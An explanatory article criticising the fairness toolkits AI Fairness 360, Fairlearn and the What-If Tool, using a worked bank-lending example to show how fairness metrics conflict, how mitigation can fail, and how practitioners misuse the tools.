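# Criticism of open-source fairness toolkits: AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool

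## What do fairness toolkits do, and how do AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool differ?

A fairness toolkit is a free software package that measures whether a machine-learning model (a program that learns from past records to predict new cases) treats groups of people differently. Some toolkits also change the model, its data or its decisions to narrow the difference. The best known are IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-If Tool, which all date from 2018. Most of their users are practitioners, people who build, test or deploy models at work.

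Take a bank that wants a model to decide who gets a loan. It has 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 500 would repay, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 would. (A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The example assumes that it knows.)

The protected attribute is the characteristic by which a toolkit compares groups. Here it is membership of A or B; in practice it is usually something like sex, race or age. The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome the model is predicting, is 50% in A and 20% in B. AIF360 calls the two sides of such a comparison privileged and unprivileged. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), who introduced the toolkit in *AI Fairness 360*, tie the word "privileged" to a historical and systematic advantage. Software cannot infer that history from the data, so the user has to specify which column holds the protected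 attribute, which value marks the privileged group and which outcome counts as favourable.

A fairness metric is a number that summarises how a dataset's labels (the recorded outcomes) or a model's decisions differ between groups. Two simple metrics can be calculated directly from the bank's records. Statistical parity difference subtracts A's base rate from B's, giving 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, where 0 means no gap. Disparate impact divides B's base rate by A's, giving 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, where 1 means no gap. Once the bank has a model, the same formulas apply to its decisions, using the selection rate (the share of a group that receives the favourable decision) instead of the base rate. Other metrics compare errors, such as the share of good payers whom the model turns away, and a model that passes one metric can fail another.

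### Where mitigation acts

A mitigation algorithm alters the data, the training or the decisions to improve a fairness metric. Before training, it can edit or reweight the bank's records. During training, it can add a fairness goal to the model's training objective. Adversarial debiasing does this by training a second model to infer each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and penalising the first model when the second is correct. After training, an algorithm can change the decisions without changing the model, for instance by setting a different pass mark for each group.

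The choice often depends on how much of the system the user can access. A bank that buys its scoring model from a supplier and sees only the scores can't adjust anything except the decisions.

Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012 and AIF360 includes, acts on the data. It gives every record a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of records that would fall in a cell if group and repayment were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually does. In the bank's data, each group makes up half of the applicants, and 700 of the 2,000 would repay, so P(repay) is 0.35. The weight for A's repayers is therefore 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.25 = 0.7. The same formula gives the weights for the other cells.

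| Applicants | Actual number | Number if group and repayment were unrelated | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 500 | 350 | 0.7 | 350 |
| A, would default | 500 | 650 | 1.3 | 650 |
| B, would repay | 200 | 350 | 1.75 | 350 |
| B, would default | 800 | 650 | 0.8125 | 650 |

The weighted repayment rate is now 35% in both groups, so statistical parity difference is 0 and disparate impact is 1. The weights leave the records unchanged and alter only how much each one counts in training. A mistake about a good payer in B now counts two and a half times as much as a mistake about a good payer in A. The weights do not change who would repay, and they do not guarantee equal selection rates, because the model can still use income and other features, which may differ between the groups.

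Bellamy and colleagues tested AIF360's algorithms on three standard datasets of census incomes, German credit records and COMPAS criminal-risk scores, repeating each test over 25 random splits of the data. Reweighing improved the fairness metrics with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification, which favours unprivileged applicants and disfavours privileged ones where the model is least certain, improved the metrics considerably but reduced accuracy significantly. Two methods that aim to equalise error rates barely changed fairness or accuracy. Results were much noisier on the German data, which has only 1,000 records, and this matters for anyone with a small dataset.

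### The three toolkits compared

The teams describe their own software in the AIF360 paper, *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) and *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019). Fairlearn's maintainers also keep a comparison of rival toolkits, with release dates as of June 2026, in their *Frequently asked questions*.

| | AI Fairness 360 | Fairlearn | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
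| Origin | IBM Research, September 2018 | Microsoft Research, May 2018 | Google, September 2018 |
| Home now | Linux Foundation's AI programme | Independent community project since 2021 | Google's PAIR group |
| Latest release | 0.6.1, April 2024 | 0.14.0, June 2026 | 1.8.1, October 2021 |
| Form | Code library with a web demonstration | Code library with teaching material | Interactive visual display |
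| Metrics | About 70, for data and decisions | Any performance measure, split by group, plus ready-made fairness metrics | Accuracy and error measures for each group |
| Mitigation | Nine algorithms at launch, more since; data, training and decisions | A smaller set; data, training and decisions | Adjusts decision thresholds only |
| Models | Mainly two-outcome classifiers on tabular data | Classification and regression | Classification and regression |
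| Fit with scikit-learn | Similar commands, own data format; compatible functions added later | Follows its conventions | Through a prediction function that the user writes |
| Intended user | Researchers and developers; business users for the demonstration | Data scientists | People who want to test a model with little or no code |

Scikit-learn is a widely used Python library for conventional machine learning. Its models share two basic commands, one to train ("fit") and one to predict, so a tool that uses the same commands is easy to add to a practitioner's existing code.

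AIF360 is a catalogue of fairness methods. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes it as a summer project by staff in India and the United States who wanted to gather methods scattered across research papers and let people run them in one standard way. Every step takes in a dataset and outputs a new one, with a record of which algorithm changed it, so a user can swap one method for another and compare the results.

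The figure of 71 metrics somewhat overstates the number of distinct fairness measures. According to the developers' account of their tests, the total includes ordinary classification metrics as well as fairness metrics. Many of the rest are calculated from one table of right and wrong predictions, with the same error rate counted once as a difference between groups and again as a ratio. Bellamy and colleagues defend the breadth by arguing that no single metric suits every context.

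AI Fairness 360 has added algorithms since its launch, and its README, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists fifteen. Two of the additions came from Fairlearn, according to SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.4.0 Release Notes* (2021). Both toolkits also include versions of adversarial debiasing and of methods that adjust decisions by group, so the choice between them depends more on how a practitioner wants to work than on which methods they offer.

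Fairlearn, by contrast, started with a single algorithm. Miro Dudik of Microsoft Research wrote the package to accompany a research paper on reducing unfairness in two-outcome classifiers. According to the project history in Fairlearn's *About Us*, when Dudik, Hanna Wallach and others took the package to industry, they found that practitioners rarely had that exact problem and usually needed to find out first whether their model was failing, and for whom. Assessment therefore became a key part of the package.

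Fairlearn's central tool, MetricFrame, takes three columns, which for the bank would be who repaid, what the model decided and who belongs to which group. The user chooses a performance measure, and MetricFrame returns its value for each group and the gaps between groups. Users can supply their own metrics, so Fairlearn has no fixed number to compare with AIF360's 71. For mitigation, Fairlearn can remove linear correlations with the protected attribute from the data, train a model under a fairness constraint, or choose a separate threshold for each group. Many of these methods wrap around an ordinary model from scikit-learn or any other library that uses the same fit and predict commands. The documentation also covers the social setting of a model, and the maintainers write there that no software can guarantee fairness.

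The What-If Tool lets users explore a trained model by loading it with a sample of data. Each person in the sample appears as a dot that the user can sort, colour, open and edit. The tool uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can work with almost any classifier or regression model. On an ordinary laptop, it can hold only about 100,000 rows of tabular data.

Wexler and colleagues show how such probing can reveal a pattern that group averages would not have exposed, using a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000. The network predicted that one person earned less than that. Raising that person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 increased the score for a high income from 0.336 to 0.991, as expected. But the most similar person whom the network placed in the high bracket had reported no capital gains. A plot of the score against capital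 gains showed that the network had learned to treat a small gain, but not a zero, as a sign of low income.

The What-If Tool finds the "most similar" person by comparing two people's features. It divides the difference in each numeric feature by that feature's standard deviation, assigns a penalty for each categorical feature that differs, and by default sums the results. A different rule might pick a different person.

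On a second screen, which deals with groups, the user can state how costly a wrongly granted loan is compared with a wrongly refused one, and then choose among five strategies for setting thresholds: one threshold for everybody, separate thresholds based on cost alone, equal selection rates, "equal opportunity", or equal accuracy. None of these strategies changes the model itself. If the bank chose equal selection rates, the tool would search for thresholds that let through similar shares of A and B. In the census example, this meant a higher threshold for men and a lower one for women.

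The same fairness term can mean different things in different toolkits. Bellamy and colleagues define equal opportunity by the share of actual positives that a model identifies, which for the bank means the share of good payers who get a loan. Read literally, Wexler and colleagues' list of strategies defines it by correct predictions among the people the model *selected*, which is a different quantity.

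Google's team first hoped the What-If Tool would reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. The team changed its plan after user trials, because the tool requires users to already have a trained model and a dataset, and few outsiders do.

### Upkeep in 2026

Only Fairlearn still has regular releases. The *fairlearn* page on piwheels, a site that builds Python packages, lists new versions from December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already gives the next version number. Fairlearn's old visual dashboard has moved to Microsoft's separate Responsible AI Toolbox.

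LF AI Foundation's *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020) announced that IBM had moved AIF360 to the foundation, a neutral host. piwheels' *aif360* lists versions from 14 September 2018 to 8 April 2024, and the last of these was still the newest on PyPI, the official Python index, in October 2026. Because of this gap, Python 3.11 is the only version that both AIF360 and Fairlearn officially support. AIF360's instructions cover Python 3.8 to 3.11 and warn of conflicts with other packages, while Fairlearn now requires 3.11 or later. The What-If Tool has gone longest without a release, more than five years.

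Mim, Vares and colleagues examined about 60 fairness tools on GitHub in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025). They trained a classifier on roughly 1,000 other projects whose state of maintenance was known, then applied it to the fairness tools. It rated 32.2% active and 62.7% inactive, and owners had formally frozen the remaining 5.1%. Within three years, 53% of the fairness projects had become inactive. Projects backed by a company or another non-academic organisation tended to be the most stable.

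*Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) also arrived at 32%, for 62 tools. This is weak confirmation, because the two studies share a lead author and much the same sample. Both also judge activity largely by changes to the code, which is a generous test. The second study counts all three toolkits as active, although the What-If Tool's latest release dates from 2021. The release date is probably the better guide for practitioners, since the release is what they install.

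### Systems that generate text

None of the three toolkits supplies a fairness metric made for chatbots and other systems that write text. AIF360 works mainly on tables of data with a label for each person. Its designers left room for other kinds of data, but the metrics in its introductory file concern datasets and predictions. The What-If Tool's measures cover only classification and regression. Google offers a separate program for generated text, the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), and its *Using LIT with Gemma* explains how to use the program on Gemma, one of the company's language models. LIT highlights which parts of a prompt most influenced a stretch of the answer, which helps with debugging but does not compare groups of people.

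Fairlearn comes closest, but only indirectly. Its maintainers write that they have "not (yet) looked at" image or text data, though its metrics can evaluate any classifier, regardless of data type. A tester could have a chatbot answer the same loan enquiry from customers of A and B, mark each answer as helpful or not, and pass the marks to MetricFrame. The tester would have to do the hard part, deciding what counts as a helpful answer, outside the toolkit. More specialised software exists, such as LangTest, which John Snow Labs built for testing language models, but only 10 of the 62 tools in the second 2025 study support language models or other text processing.

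## Why can one model pass one fairness metric and fail another?

The bank in the lending example has now trained a model. In A, the model approves 500 of the 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 repay and 100 default. In B, it approves 200 of the 1,000, of whom 160 repay and 40 default. It also rejects 100 applicants in A and 40 in B who would have repaid. Four rates summarise these results.

| Rate | Formula | A | B |
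|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved / all applicants | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | good payers approved / all good payers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | defaulters approved / all defaulters | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Precision | good payers approved / all approved | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Most group fairness metrics compare one of these rates, or a combination of them, between groups. According to *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), AIF360 treats a difference from −0.1 to 0.1 or a ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 as fair.

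| Metric | Formula | Result | Within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | selection rate in B − selection rate in A | −0.30 | No |
| Disparate impact ratio | selection rate in B / selection rate in A | 0.4 | No |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR in B − TPR in A | 0 | Yes |
| Average odds difference | ½ × [(FPR in B − FPR in A) + (TPR in B − TPR in A)] | −0.075 | Yes |
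| Precision difference | precision in B − precision in A | 0 | Yes |

Average odds difference passes only because it is an average. The gap in false positive rates is −0.15, which would fail by itself, but averaging it with the zero gap in true positive rates halves it. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out completely, so AIF360 also has a version that averages their absolute values. Bellamy and colleagues interpret a negative value as a benefit to the privileged group. Here the value is negative because defaulters in A are four times as likely to get a loan as defaulters in B, and it is doubtful that people benefit from a loan they can't repay.

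A real bank could calculate selection rates and precision from its own records, but both error rates depend on whether the people it refused would have repaid, which it doesn't know. *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for both credit and criminal-risk data.

### Where the conflict comes from

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained conflicts of this kind with one equation, in which p is a group's base rate:

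FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

The equation follows from counting. In a group of n applicants, pn are good payers, and the model approves TPR × pn of them. At a precision of 0.8, there is one bad loan for every four good ones. In general, there are (1 − precision)/precision bad loans for each good one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of good payers approved gives the number of defaulters approved. Dividing that by the total number of defaulters, (1 − p)n, gives the false positive rate.

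The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. These rates differ only because the base rates differ, since precision and true positive rate are the same in both groups.

By the same counting, a group's selection rate equals p × TPR / precision, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate (TPR), their disparate impact ratio is therefore the ratio of their base rates, here 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

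The bank could still raise the ratio to 0.8 by approving 400 people in B. But B has only 200 good payers, so precision in B could not exceed 0.5. If the model approved all 200, B's true positive rate would be 1.0 against A's 0.8, and the equal opportunity difference would rise to 0.2, which is out of range. The bank would be lending to 40 more good payers and at least 160 more defaulters.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, the criminal-risk score. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right. The reoffending rate in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so at any cut-off where precision was equal, the error rates could not all be. (Anyone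 who repeats the analysis in AIF360 should check the labels. Chouldechova's "positive" is a high-risk rating, whereas AIF360's favourable outcome is not reoffending, so her false positives are the toolkit's false negatives.)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They set three conditions. A score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance in each group; people who truly have the outcome should get the same average score in each group; and so should people who do not have it. Only two situations allow all three at once:

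- **Equal base rates.** Giving everyone the same score then satisfies the conditions, though it tells the bank nothing about individuals.
- **Perfect prediction.** A model that makes no errors has no errors to distribute unequally.

Certain fairness metrics are mathematically impossible to satisfy at once except in special cases, a problem called metric incompatibility. For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova's equation allows one more exception. A bank that never lent to a defaulter would have a precision of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups, and could approve the same share of good payers in each. Satisfying those metrics still would not bring the disparate impact ratio to 1 when base rates differ. A perfect model would approve 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, for a ratio of 0.4.

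### How much does a tolerance help?

In practice nobody asks for exact equality, and AIF360's ranges allow small differences. If 30% of A and 27% of B were good payers, a model with the same precision and true positive rate as the bank's would pass all five tests, with a disparate impact ratio of 0.9, a statistical parity difference of −0.03 and an average odds difference of about −0.006.

Majumder and colleagues' results on COMPAS show the effect of a larger gap. Before mitigation, their model had a disparate impact ratio of 0.432 and a true positive rate gap of −0.273, but its precision differed by only 0.04 between groups. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.89 and cut the true positive rate gap to −0.004. Statistical parity and average odds differences also came into range, but the precision gap grew to 0.138, just outside the range. On the German credit data, all five measures passed after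 reweighing, but the model was approving 97.5% of applicants, so outcomes could differ little between groups.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 0.50 for both groups, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates within two percentage points of the first group's. But by Chouldechova's equation, the second group's precision then falls from 68.5% to about 54%, compared with 73.1% for the first group.

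So a model can come close to satisfying several metrics at once, though the impossibility results are sometimes quoted as if they ruled this out. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tighter tolerance requires data closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. The bank's groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, which are too far apart. If their true positive rates were equal, a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 would leave B's precision at half of A's.

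### Choosing among 70 metrics

These conflicts predate the toolkits. ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing two years before AIF360 existed, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that their theorem applies equally to scores assigned by human decision-makers. A toolkit that calculates several metrics side by side at least shows the conflict to a bank that would otherwise have looked at only one.

This is a good reply to the charge that the software is defective, but it doesn't tell the bank which metric to use. Someone who chooses equal opportunity accepts repayment as the test of who deserves a loan. Someone who thinks group B repays less often because of past exclusion has a reason to reject that test and compare selection rates instead. A third person may care most that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, and will check precision. More data would not settle the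 disagreement, because it is about what the bank owes its applicants. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Bellamy and colleagues accept the impossibility result and say that the choice among AIF360's 70 or so metrics should depend on subject knowledge and "worldview".

Majumder and colleagues tried to reduce the number of fairness metrics that users need to check. They trained logistic regression models on seven datasets, with and without bias mitigation, and repeated each test 25 times on different splits of the data. They then sorted the 26 classification metrics into seven groups whose members rose and fell together. They recommend deciding which kinds of fairness matter and testing one metric from each relevant group.

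The finding confirms that metrics in AIF360's catalogue overlap. One of the seven metric groups contains only the overall selection rate, which does not compare groups of people. The six metrics in another had values so small that they almost never left the fair range, whatever the model, and the paper advises ignoring them.

The recommendation to test one metric per group is riskier. Equal opportunity difference and disparate impact ratio ended up in the same group because they usually moved together on those seven datasets, and Bellamy and colleagues had noticed a similar correlation in their own tests. Yet the bank's model scores a perfect 0 on equal opportunity difference and 0.4 on disparate impact ratio. A practitioner who picked equal opportunity to represent the group would miss the gap in approvals. Majumder and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting that practitioners report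 one metric that passes and one that fails when metrics within a group disagree, but practitioners have to calculate more than one metric to find out whether they disagree.

### The 0.8 threshold

The lower limit of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the National Law Review. The rule compares each group's hiring rate with the highest group's rate, and treats a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign.

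AIF360 applies the 0.8 threshold well outside hiring and adds an upper limit of 1.2, which the four-fifths rule does not contain. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, not 1.2, so the result can depend on which group the user labels as privileged. If a model selects 41% of the unprivileged group and 50% of the privileged group, the ratio is 0.82 and the model passes. If the user swaps the labels, the ratio becomes 1.22 and the same model fails.

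The same decisions can also pass a metric based on the difference between two groups' selection rates and fail one based on their ratio. Selection rates of 1% and 2% differ by 0.01, which passes, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails. Ruggieri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the groups with the largest differences are not those with the largest ratios, so a bank's choice between the two metrics affects whom it tries to help.

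A more basic objection is that the ratio is not the legal test of discrimination. Ruggieri and colleagues, citing Watkins, McKenna and Chen, say that it is wrong to call the ratio "disparate impact". In US employment law, as the law firm Hinckley Allen explains, a disparity is only the first step in a case. The plaintiff must also show that a particular practice caused it. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate effect. A toolkit's ratio is relevant to the first step, but no metric can establish business necessity. The toolkit's mitigation algorithms might help with the last step by searching for a model that predicts equally well with a smaller gap.

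The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the guidelines, relies on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

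The Act still prohibits disparate impact in employment, even when guidance is withdrawn. Experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, advise employers to keep checking for it. Toolkit users should treat 0.8 as a convention and justify any threshold for the decision at hand.

### Gains that disappear on new data

A model may still fail the chosen fairness metric after mitigation. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a rival toolkit and compared it with Fairlearn's "reductions" method, using the gap in true positive rates between groups as the measure. The reductions method repeatedly changes how much each training record counts until the model meets a fairness constraint.

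| Model and data | Fairlearn, training data | Fairlearn, new data | OxonFair, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census incomes | 0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| Random forest, census incomes | 0% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| XGBoost, heart attack complications | 0% | 11.8% | 2.9% |

The zeros are an example of the perfect-prediction exception. All three models had memorised their training data and made no errors on it, so the constraint had nothing to equalise and no effect. The errors, and the gap, appeared when the models were used on new people. OxonFair avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each group, using data held out from training. Accuracy on new data was the same for both toolkits in the first two tests, and two percentage points lower for OxonFair in the third.

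The comparison's setup somewhat favours OxonFair. The models used default settings, which made memorising easy, and the team had removed some men from the heart data to make it unfair. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning can avoid much of the problem, and that on simple tabular data their toolkit is "largely comparable with Fairlearn". In a separate test of equal selection rates, Fairlearn had the smaller gap across three racial groups (0.7% against 2.1%), but OxonFair had the smaller gap with five groups (1.9% against 3.8%).

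The OxonFair paper criticizes AIF360 more for limited control than for overfitting. By its count, each mitigation method in AIF360 can enforce fewer than four definitions of fairness, compared with five in Fairlearn and at least 14 in OxonFair's single method. The paper also reports that AIF360 could handle only two groups at a time, so including it in the comparison required merging every race other than white into one group.

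### Parity that makes people worse off

The bank could also reach a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 by leaving approvals in B unchanged and cutting those in A from 500 to 250. At least 150 good payers in A would lose their loans, and nobody in B would gain one. Because the metric measures only the ratio, this change would get the same score as an improvement.

Error rates have the same weakness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that making predictions less accurate for a group can, in some circumstances, lower its false positive rate. In its pretrial detention example, the Black defendants a court would detain once the rates were equal are "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest. A false positive rate can also fall without any change in how a model treats people. If the bank received 800 more applications from people in group A who would certainly default, and the model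 refused them all, A's false positive rate would drop from 0.20 to about 0.08.

AIF360's equalised odds method changes some of the model's decisions at random, using probabilities it calculates, so two applicants with identical records can get different decisions.

Delaney and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead, in which the user sets a minimum that every group must reach and the software maximises accuracy above it. On a set of skin images, for example, they required the model to find at least 70% of true cases in each group. The target can't be met by finding fewer cases in the better-served group, but the method still has drawbacks. If the bank required a true positive rate of 0.9, it would have to approve 50 more good payers in A and 20 more in B. Even if precision stayed at 0.8, it would also make 17 or 18 more bad loans, and the disparate impact ratio would still be 0.4.

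## What happens when practitioners try to use the toolkits?

To choose between the bank's metrics, a user has to know what each one measures and leaves out. Lee and Singh (2021), in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, compared six toolkits, including AIF360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool, with what industry practitioners needed from them.

Thirunahari's slides on the paper describe a four-step study. Lee and Singh first used a focus group to identify well-known toolkits, then compared the features of the six they selected. Next, they interviewed practitioners who had already dealt with fairness problems, asking what an ideal toolkit would offer and how close each of the six came. Finally, they checked the findings with an anonymous survey of a larger group. The interviews and survey revealed gaps in three areas.

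| Area | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Ease of use | A steep learning curve; little guidance on choosing a metric; too much information, or complex results made too simple; no "translation" for non-technical colleagues; difficulty finding a suitable toolkit |
| Features | Coverage of only part of the work of building a model; little information about possible mitigation |
| Fit to context | Difficulty adapting a toolkit to a particular use, or adding it to an existing system |

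Deng and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* that Lee and Singh ranked AIF360 and Fairlearn among the most useful and best documented toolkits. But the gaps apply to the whole field, and each toolkit's features suggest where it is weakest. AIF360 users have the most to learn because its catalogue is long. Fairlearn fits easily into scikit-learn code, but its users still have to choose a fairness measure. The What-If Tool's display is probably the easiest to show to a colleague who doesn't program, but the tool covers the least of the work.

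Information overload is hard to fix without oversimplifying. A single pass-or-fail result is easy to read but can hide a gap, as average odds difference did for the bank's model. Few readers would find that gap in a printout of every AIF360 metric.

Guidance on choosing a metric might help more. Aequitas, a toolkit from the University of Chicago, includes a flowchart called a "fairness tree", which Lenders and Calders (2023) reproduce in *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools*. The user first chooses between fair representation and fair errors. A user who chooses fair errors then states whether the model's decisions punish or assist people, and whether they reach only a very small share of the population. Each path ends at one metric. A loan assists people, so a bank concerned with errors would end at a metric for applicants it wrongly rejects. But the bank would still have to choose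 between representation and errors itself, and its critics disagree on that choice.

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle* (2022), addresses the limited coverage of model building by proposing methods for each stage from design to monitoring. Monitoring matters because a model that passes a test in January may fail it in June if different people have started to apply.

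In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) had 20 practitioners use fairness toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario, and found that the toolkits strongly influenced those decisions. The toolkits were TensorFlow Fairness Indicators and Aequitas, according to the review *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), so the result is only indirect evidence about the three compared here. If it also applies to them, the metric that a toolkit displays most prominently could affect decisions such as who gets a loan.

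Richardson and colleagues also produced a rubric for evaluating toolkits. Lenders and Calders object that some of its criteria, such as "[tool] can detect bias", are too vague for a developer to know what to build. AIF360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool would all meet that criterion even if the user had picked an unsuitable metric.

### Eleven practitioners at work

Lee and Singh mostly gathered opinions about toolkits. Deng and colleagues, a team that included both of them, watched people use AIF360 and Fairlearn. Eleven industry practitioners thought aloud as they worked on a model for a student-tutoring programme. The team then ran an anonymous survey to see how widely the findings applied. Between 21 and 56 people answered each question.

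Nine of the eleven treated sex as a sensitive feature, and seven of those removed or ignored the sensitive features. Researchers call it "fairness through unawareness" when someone deletes the protected attribute in the mistaken belief that this makes a model fair.

The bank's data can show why the belief is mistaken. Suppose the bank deletes the group column but keeps each applicant's district. Most of group A lives in the north and most of group B in the south. Half of A and a fifth of B would repay wherever they live, so district doesn't predict repayment within either group.

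| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from A | 800, of whom 400 would repay | 200, of whom 100 would repay |
| Applicants from B | 200, of whom 40 would repay | 800, of whom 160 would repay |
| Repayment rate in the district | 44% | 26% |

A model trained on this data without the group column would learn that northerners are safer borrowers. If the bank lent to everyone with a predicted repayment rate above 40%, it would approve everyone in the north and nobody in the south. It would therefore approve 80% of A and 20% of B, a disparate impact ratio of 0.25. It would also approve 80% of the good payers in A but only 20% of those in B. District would be acting as a proxy, a feature that stands in for the deleted group column.

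The model also makes wrong predictions about individuals. It rejects southerners from A, though half of them would repay, and approves northerners from B, though four-fifths of them would default.

Deleting the column altogether also prevents the bank from discovering any of this, because group metrics can't be calculated without data on who belongs to which group. A bank may have legal reasons to keep sex or race out of a model's inputs, but it can still measure the results by group. MetricFrame takes the group column separately from the model's decisions, so the model never has to use it.

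Lenders and Calders report that auditors in earlier interview studies often had no information on people's gender or race.

Participants also changed the problem to suit the software. Seven had framed the task as predicting a number, such as a student's mark (regression), but five of them switched to sorting students into categories, such as pass and fail (classification).

That switch throws away information. If the pass mark is 10 out of 20, a student who will score 3 and a student who will score 9 both count as failing, although the first probably needs more help. It can also hide bias. Suppose a group of girls and boys will all score 9, and the model predicts 9 for the boys but 4 for the girls. It underestimates every girl by five marks, yet it correctly classifies everyone as failing, so the error rates are equal.

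The toolkits are more to blame for this than the participants. AIF360 deals mainly with two-outcome classifiers. Fairlearn also supports regression, so the obstacle for its users may have been the examples and documentation rather than missing functions.

Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples. Programmers often do this, but whoever wrote the example code for a fairness check has already decided which group is privileged, which outcome is favourable and which metric to report.

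Those decisions may not suit a new task. In a lending example, the favourable outcome is a prediction that someone will repay, because that person then gets a loan. In a tutoring programme, a prediction that a student will fail may get the student help. A practitioner who adapted the lending code by marking "pass" as favourable would see a low ratio for girls as a sign of harm, when it could mean that more girls were getting tutoring. Only one of the eleven participants reasoned about the consequences of the chosen metric.

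There were too few participants to estimate how common the mistakes are. Even if the nine who treated sex as sensitive were a random sample, seven out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The participants were also using unfamiliar software on somebody else's problem, while a team working on its own model would have more time and know its data better. The sessions are more useful for showing how a competent practitioner can go wrong, and the software would give no warning about several of the errors.

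### Toolkits in public code

To find evidence of use outside study sessions, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues (*Fairness Set and Forgotten*, 2025) searched GitHub in March 2025 for Python code that imported any of seven toolkits, including AIF360 and Fairlearn. They excluded the What-If Tool because it is mainly a visual display and lacks a conventional programming interface. Neither this study nor Deng and colleagues' sessions show how practitioners use that tool.

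The search found 1,096 repositories (folders of project code), which two of the researchers sorted by hand. Replication packages for research papers made up 25.1%, and academic or teaching material another 23.6%. Only 31 repositories, or 2.8%, were applied machine-learning projects. The team then removed copies, duplicates and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation, and kept 20.

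IBM always meant AIF360 for researchers as well as developers, which partly explains the large share of research and teaching material. But that leaves little public evidence of applied use. The final versions of the 20 projects contained 106 calls to fairness functions.

| Toolkit | Calls that measure bias | Calls that mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 50 | 1 |
| AIF360 | 34 | 6 |
| Aequitas | 11 | 0 |
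| Themis-ML | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 99 (93.4%) | 7 (6.6%) |

Counting calls somewhat exaggerates the imbalance. If a project checked its model with five metrics and then corrected it with one algorithm, 83% of its calls would be for measurement. Counting projects is probably a better guide, and Cannavale and colleagues found mitigation algorithms in only four of the 20.

Measuring bias without mitigating it isn't necessarily a failure, either. A team might find no gap worth correcting, or it might respond to one by collecting better data or abandoning the model. Five of the 20 projects forecast energy use, air quality or share prices, and it is hard to say whom such a model could treat unfairly. Their developers may have added a fairness metric as an exercise.

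Several of the projects look like coursework, although the researchers tried to exclude it. Two have the same course code in their names, and nine received their last commit (saved change) between 1 and 17 December 2024, around the end of a university term. GitHub users give stars to projects they like. KServe, a platform for running trained models, has more than 4,000 stars, but none of the other 19 projects has more than two.

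Cannavale and colleagues found that code for measuring fairness had a median lifetime of about 620 days and code for mitigating bias about 140 days. Developers rarely changed either after adding it. Cannavale and colleagues conclude that projects treat fairness as something to check once rather than to maintain.

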